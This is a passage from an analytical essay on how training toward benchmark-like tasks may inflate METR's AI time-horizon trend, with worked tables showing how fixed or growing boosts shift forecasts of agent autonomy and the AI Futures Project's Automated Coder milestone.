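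Two differences limit the comparison with AI. Taping over the gaps in a car's bodywork for a test does nothing for its owner, whereas practice on programming tasks teaches a model at least some useful programming. A growing boost should therefore account for a smaller share of measured progress in AI than it did in European cars. The measurements are also much better for cars. Fuel per kilometre means the same thing in a laboratory and on a motorway, and any bias in drivers' records probably stayed about the same from year to year, so it barely affected the trend. OpenAI's success rates are harder to compare between reports because the tasks, the people who set them and the scoring method can all change.

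## What each case does to forecasts of agent autonomy

Forecasters use the trend line to predict when agents will do long tasks alone, so an error in the line makes those dates wrong. The example here starts from a measured horizon of 40 hours, which is roughly a working week and about what the press reported for GPT-6 Astra, and uses METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months. The milestones are 167 hours, which METR counts as a month of work, and 2,000 hours, about a year of work. For simplicity, the example assumes that targeting is the only reason benchmark horizons exceed horizons on ordinary work.

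### One measurement, three sets of dates

A model with a 40-hour horizon is 2.06 doublings short of 167 hours and 5.64 short of 2,000. At 3.6 months per doubling, models reach those milestones after 7.4 and 20.3 months.

Suppose a fixed boost makes every benchmark horizon four times too long. The best model's true horizon is then 10 hours, and both milestones are two doublings further away, which delays them by 7.2 months.

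In the growing case, suppose a growing boost has supplied a quarter of the measured slope for the past two years and will continue to. Of the 3.33 measured doublings a year, 2.5 are real, so the true doubling time is 4.8 months. The boost has added 1.67 doublings over the two years, so the true horizon is 12.6 hours.

| Case | True horizon now | True doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
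|---|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 40 hours | 3.6 months | 7.4 months (June 2027) | 20.3 months (July 2028) |
| Fixed fourfold boost | 10 hours | 3.6 months | 14.6 months (February 2028) | 27.5 months (March 2029) |
| Growing boost | 12.6 hours | 4.8 months | 17.9 months (May 2028) | 35.1 months (October 2029) |

The calendar dates count from mid-November 2026. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's release in September would make them all about two months earlier.

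The growing boost delays the work month by 10.5 months and the work year by 14.8, longer than the fixed boost does, even though it leaves a higher true horizon today. Eight months of each delay come from the level, because the model has to make up 1.67 doublings at 4.8 months each. The slope adds 1.2 months for every doubling between 40 hours and the milestone, or 2.5 months for the work month and 6.8 for the work year.

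A slope error of this kind always comes with a level error, because the growing boost that steepens the trend also raises its current level. Correcting only one of the two still leaves the forecast too early. A forecast that uses the true doubling time but starts from 40 hours puts both milestones 8 months too early. A forecast that starts from 12.6 hours but keeps the 3.6-month doubling time puts the work month 4.5 months too early and the work year 8.8 months too early.

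The delay depends on how fast the boost grows. The training experiments suggested 0.1 to 0.5 doublings a year, and OpenAI's records of internal work were consistent with up to almost one. The last row shows what would follow if the boost explained the entire difference between the November trend and METR's trend since 2019.

| Growth of the boost (doublings a year) | True doubling time | True horizon now | Delay to 167 hours | Delay to 2,000 hours |
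|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 months | 35 hours | 1.0 month | 1.4 months |
| 0.5 | 4.2 months | 20 hours | 5.5 months | 7.8 months |
| 0.83 | 4.8 months | 12.6 hours | 10.5 months | 14.8 months |
| 1.0 | 5.1 months | 10 hours | 13.5 months | 19.0 months |
| 1.5 | 6.4 months | 5.2 hours | 25 months | 35 months |

For comparison, an ordinary measurement error of a factor of two in the 40-hour figure moves every date by 3.6 months. At least for these milestones, a boost that grows by 0.1 doublings a year therefore matters less than measurement error in a single horizon.

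### If the boost stops growing

Suppose instead that the boost stops growing in November 2026, perhaps because RL can't take a larger share of training compute. Over the next year, the true horizon still grows from 12.6 hours to 71, as it would have if the boost had kept growing, and the true dates for both milestones are the same as before. But the benchmark's doubling time lengthens from 3.6 to 4.8 months, so the measured horizon at the end of that year is 226 hours instead of the 403 expected from the old trend. AI progress would appear to have slowed by a quarter.

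It would be a mistake to take the slower line as good news. An analyst who knew about the boost would also be wrong to keep subtracting a quarter of the slope out of habit, because the slope would now be correct. That analyst would get a doubling time of 6.4 months and forecast the work-year milestone 7.7 months too late.

### What a month-long horizon would let an agent do

The dates above are estimates of when a model would succeed at half of such tasks, not of when companies could hand them over. In his note for METR, Kwa points out that some work would need a success rate of 98% or more before anyone automated it, especially where mistakes are costly or hard to spot. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the amount of automated work, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person longer to fix.

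The meaning of very long horizons is also unclear, since most months-long projects involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a three-year job alone, or only with the feedback a manager would normally give. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so they can't show which.

Cotra makes nearly the opposite point in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026). She argues that long projects are often collections of shorter ones, so if agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide a project of any size among the rest. She doubts that this would fully work, because splitting a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. But if it worked for many software projects, the important threshold would be one or two doublings away instead of six, and its date would depend much more on the level of the trend than on its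 slope.

### How the AI Futures model uses a time horizon

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario of very fast progress, built the best-known forecasting model that starts from METR's trend. The model's main early milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so capable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete as well.

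The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts by extending METR's time-horizon trend to a guess at the horizon an Automated Coder would need. It then adjusts for the possibility that compute, staff and other inputs will grow more slowly, that AI will speed up AI research, and that each doubling of the horizon will be easier than the last. Once coding is automated, the model no longer uses the horizon, and the speed of progress depends mainly on how well AI systems choose and interpret experiments. An error in the Automated Coder's date therefore shifts every later milestone.

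A boost from benchmark targeting can affect the forecast through three of the model's settings. Any error in the slope carries over into the present doubling time. The required horizon determines whether an error in the level matters. The doubling difficulty growth factor determines how much easier or harder each doubling becomes, and a boost can distort it too.

Whether a fixed boost affects the date depends on how the forecaster chooses the required horizon. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours on ordinary work and benchmark horizons are four times too long. A forecaster who enters 2,000 hours gets a date 7.2 months too early. A forecaster who instead estimates what an Automated Coder would score on METR's tasks enters 8,000 hours and gets the right date, because the start and end of the extrapolation are both two doublings too high.

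Forecasters seem to make this correction partly by intuition. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who directs the project, cut his required horizon at 80% success from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He was comparing that model's usefulness with its measured horizon, so his new requirement already includes any boost the model had. At a doubling time of four months, the cut brings his forecast date forward by about six months.

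A growing boost doesn't cancel in this way. In the worked example, the benchmark horizon is 3.2 times the true one today. A forecaster who scaled the 2,000-hour requirement by that factor would get 6,350 hours and expect the milestone 8.8 months too early. By the time the true horizon reached 2,000 hours, the benchmark horizon would be about 34,000 hours. The forecaster would need to know how fast the boost will grow to choose that number.

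There is also no agreement on the time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In December 2025, Kokotajlo wondered whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need a 100-year horizon. Those are about ten doublings apart, which would take nearly three and a half years at four months per doubling. This uncertainty is much larger than a fixed fourfold boost.

### Why one parameter can move the date by two decades

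In the AI Futures model, the doubling difficulty growth factor sets how the progress needed to double the time horizon changes from one doubling to the next. There is a theoretical reason to expect doublings to become easier. If AI systems will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, the horizon must become infinite at some point, and steady exponential growth never reaches infinity. The data hardly constrain how fast doublings become easier. Kwa notes that changing the growth factor alone can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

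The range is so wide because small differences compound over many doublings. Let the next doubling take $d$ months and each later one $q$ times as long as the one before. The time for $n$ doublings is

$$T = d\,\frac{1-q^n}{1-q}$$

The table shows a simplified version. It starts in January 2026 with a doubling time of 5.5 months, the authors' median at the time, and puts the required horizon 12 doublings away. The last column assumes that slower growth in compute and staff halves the pace of progress from January 2029.

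| Each doubling takes | Date with steady inputs | Date if progress halves from 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% less time than the last | August 2028 | August 2028 |
| 5% less | March 2030 | June 2031 |
| The same time | July 2031 | January 2034 |
| 5% more | April 2033 | August 2037 |

A path with quickly shortening doublings reaches the requirement before the inputs slow down, while the others run into the slowdown and fall further behind. A more distant requirement or a deeper slowdown would widen the range towards the one Kwa describes. In December 2025, Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating trend in his own settings with a plain exponential, which delayed the forecast Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. Using the recent four-month doubling time moved the exponential forecast up to 2030.

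A growing boost causes larger forecast errors in a model like this if the boost made the trend appear to accelerate. When targeting takes off in 2024, the measured line bends upward. A forecaster may read the bend as evidence that doublings are getting easier, and the model then projects further bending. The next table compares this accelerating forecast, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, with the true path from the worked example, in which the boost grows but the true doubling time stays at 4.8 months.

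| Milestone | Forecast with steady 3.6-month doublings | Accelerating forecast | True time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 20.3 months | 16.1 months | 35.1 months |
| 40,000 hours (20 work years) | 35.9 months | 23.4 months | 55.8 months |

The error in the work-year forecast rises from 14.8 months to 19, and the error in the forecast for 20 work years rises from 20 months to 32. But if the acceleration is real, the error shrinks, because the extra doublings from the boost come when doublings are short. If true doublings also get 10% shorter each time, the work-year forecast is only 9.6 months too early. The size of the error therefore depends on whether the bend in the data came from AI progress or from training toward benchmarks.

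### The charge that the speed-up is temporary

Kokotajlo addressed this problem in the December 2025 post. He considered treating the faster trend since 2024 as the start of the predicted acceleration, but decided against it for two reasons. Progress on other benchmarks had also sped up, and nobody expects it to accelerate without limit. Companies also couldn't keep scaling up RL at the pace they had since 2024, so he thought a slowdown in the following year or two was more likely than not.

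A reader of the post argued that it ignored the possibility of a temporary speed-up. One author replied that the uncertainty in the present doubling time covered this, and that his median of 5.5 months was already slower than the recent trend. That is a reasonable way to include the concern, but it treats a possible future change in the rate as uncertainty about the current rate. If progress is fast now and will slow in 2027, an intermediate doubling time is too long for forecasting near milestones and may be too short for distant ones.

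The slowdown had not appeared by April 2026. The authors moved to METR's revised suite, added new models that stayed on the fast trend, and cut their doubling-time estimates to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Eli Lifland. Over 12 doublings, going from 5.5 to 4 months shortens the forecast by a year and a half.

| Forecast published | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 |
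| April 2026 | Automated Coder in mid-2028 | Automated Coder in mid-2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

The last row is more significant than it looks, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is the harder milestone. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected the milestone sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. They had written the post quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

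METR's assessment of Anthropic caused most of this change. If progress there runs at twice its old rate and AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues put that five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR would not have been surprised by any rate between 1.3 and 3 times the old one, and some of the speed-up could still be a growing boost. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 rather than treating it as one possibility.

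The forecasts also depend heavily on choices unrelated to targeting. Between April and December 2025, the group's median forecast for a superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, moved three to five years later. The biggest reason was better modeling of how much AI speeds up research before full automation, while new data mattered less. In the worked example, even the steepest plausible boost from targeting moves the dates by only about a year and a half.

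### Forecasts that avoid the benchmark

Forecasters who distrust benchmark horizons can start from other measures. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) introduced two in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because they doubted that any finite horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. The other measure is the leading AI company's revenue.

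The simple version of the uplift method has three inputs, for which Kokotajlo's median values were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months for the gain (uplift minus one), and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. With these values, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The result depends strongly on present uplift, which nobody has measured well.

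| Present coding uplift | Basis | Time until uplift reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, from a METR study | 44 months |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 months |
| 4 | Average from a survey of Anthropic staff, April 2026 | 13 months |

Uplift comes from ordinary work, so training on benchmark-like tasks can't inflate it directly. But exaggerated reports can still distort the level or slope of its trend. If staff always report twice the real gain, the forecast is five months too early but its slope is right. If their exaggeration doubles every year, the real gain doubles every 8.6 months instead of every five. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that surveys give a usable growth rate unless the bias has been increasing a lot.

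Controlled trials would be better than surveys, but they have become difficult to run. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that some developers refused to take part, or kept certain work out of the study, because they expected AI to speed it up. The true effect was therefore probably larger than the data suggested. Many developers also now run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer measures their productivity.

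The revenue method partly corrects for targeting automatically. The group found that leading companies' revenue grew tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If a growing boost inflates the ECI by the same share every year, each point corresponds to less revenue, and the projected date doesn't change. But revenue can also grow for reasons unrelated to capability, and one reader of the August post trusted this method least because some revenue comes from pilot projects and vendor-financed deals.

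All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs for each method and acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also spanned a wide range of dates. According to figures from the model's website, quoted in a reader's comment to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's uplift-based forecast put a 10% chance on an Automated Coder by November 2026, 50% by October 2027 and 90% by May 2031.

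Kwa took a different route in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). His model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures model, and leaves out time horizons because he thinks they are too poorly defined to settle how fast growth will accelerate. It consists of two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta}, \qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\ln(CS) - \ln E)\big)$$

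$S$ is software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets out of a given amount of compute, and $S'$ is its rate of improvement. $L$ is human labour, $C$ is compute, and $f$ is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the rest, so automating half the tasks doubles the labour available for each remaining one. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\zeta$ set the returns to labour and compute, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. $CS$ is effective compute. $E$ is the level of effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how fast automation rises after that.

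Kwa's median date for 99% automation of AI research was in 2032, even under cautious assumptions, including that AI never completely automates the last few tasks and that growth never accelerates by itself. Slower automation and faster diminishing returns delayed that date most, but changing either alone within the range he considered didn't push it past 2036.

Dropping time horizons removes a fixed boost from the starting point, since Kwa bases the present value of $f$ on estimates of uplift. It doesn't completely remove a slope error. He assumes that software efficiency grows fivefold a year and compute 2.6-fold, and estimating the growth in software efficiency requires some measure of capability. If AI can do 40% of research tasks and $1/v$ is 3, near the middle of his range, reaching 99% takes 5.8 years at a steady pace. If a quarter of the apparent growth in effective compute were a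 benchmark boost, it would take 7.8 years.

That two-year delay would disappear if $v$ came from uplift studies repeated over several years, because these would measure how fast automation rises per year without needing a capability score. Kwa lists such studies among the ways to improve his estimates. He also suggests estimating $v$ from time horizons, perhaps with a correction for the difference between real and benchmark horizons. A single correction factor would stay accurate only if the boost were fixed.

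### Which mistake costs more

Suppose a company needs 18 months to secure its systems against agents that can work alone for a month, and starts in November 2026. If the fast line is right, those agents arrive after 7.4 months and the company is 10.6 months late. With a fixed fourfold boost, it is 3.4 months late. With the growing boost, it finishes just in time. Waiting a year to learn which case holds would be a poor choice, because on the fast line the agents would arrive before the year was over.

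If each month of being ready too late is $k$ times as bad as each month of being ready too early, the best date to plan for is the one by which the milestone has a $1/(k+1)$ chance of having arrived. That chance is 25% for $k = 3$. For $k = 10$ it is 9%, so even a small probability that the fast line is right would justify planning for it. With $k = 10$, Kokotajlo's August figures give a date around November 2026, which means that safeguards against an Automated Coder should already be in place and that the time to prepare calmly has run out.

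The past year gives reason to take the fast line seriously. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Six weeks later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one.

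Cotra's correction may have been too large. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra in November match the top of her January range and are well short of 100, although METR measured them on a newer suite and the year isn't over. Forecasters who update on each new model can overshoot in either direction. Greenblatt lowered his estimate in 2025 because GPT-5 made atypically fast progress look less likely (*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Redwood Research, 2025). The following year he almost doubled his probability of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, from about 15% to just under 30%.

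In his newer forecast, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt expects AI to have a time horizon of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. Yet he thinks full automation of AI research within the following two years is unlikely. His view implies a very large gap between AI's horizons on checkable work and on other work, which a single horizon would hide. He has still moved his dates earlier.

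In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues for discounting forecasts based on benchmarks. He doesn't blame forecasters for extrapolating benchmarks when they had no data from real use, but he argues that people should rely on that data now that companies publish it. Someone who accepts the benchmark trend would expect agents, as early as next year, to do tasks that take people years, which is far beyond what the usage data suggest. The gap between benchmarks and real use widened mainly at the 80% level, so it supports a discount for reliability more firmly than one for the slope.

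Preparing for the wrong date can also do harm. Hurried safeguards may not suit the systems that eventually arrive, and restrictions on development delay useful products. Repeated warnings that don't come true also make the next one less convincing. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes warnings whose predicted dates have moved from a decade away to the next few years, and sometimes to the next few months, partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. It reports that even in that community, most people expect the extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. Lifland set his 2025 forecast later than his model's output to allow for unknown errors, and said in December that he was glad he had.

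Zvi advises rejecting any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows, and any plan that fails if the crucial events come later. This favours measures that stay useful if the date slips, such as better security and independent testing, over measures that make sense only in an emergency.

How much to discount the benchmark horizon also depends on the danger being forecast. An attacker using an agent to break into a computer system can try again after each failure and can tell at once when an attempt has worked. This makes the work as checkable as a benchmark task, and companies train on similar exercises. The benchmark horizon is therefore a fair guide to this risk, even if much of that horizon came from targeting, and subtracting the boost would understate the danger. But forecasting when agents could run a company's research without supervision requires the horizon on ordinary work, so the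 boost has to be subtracted.
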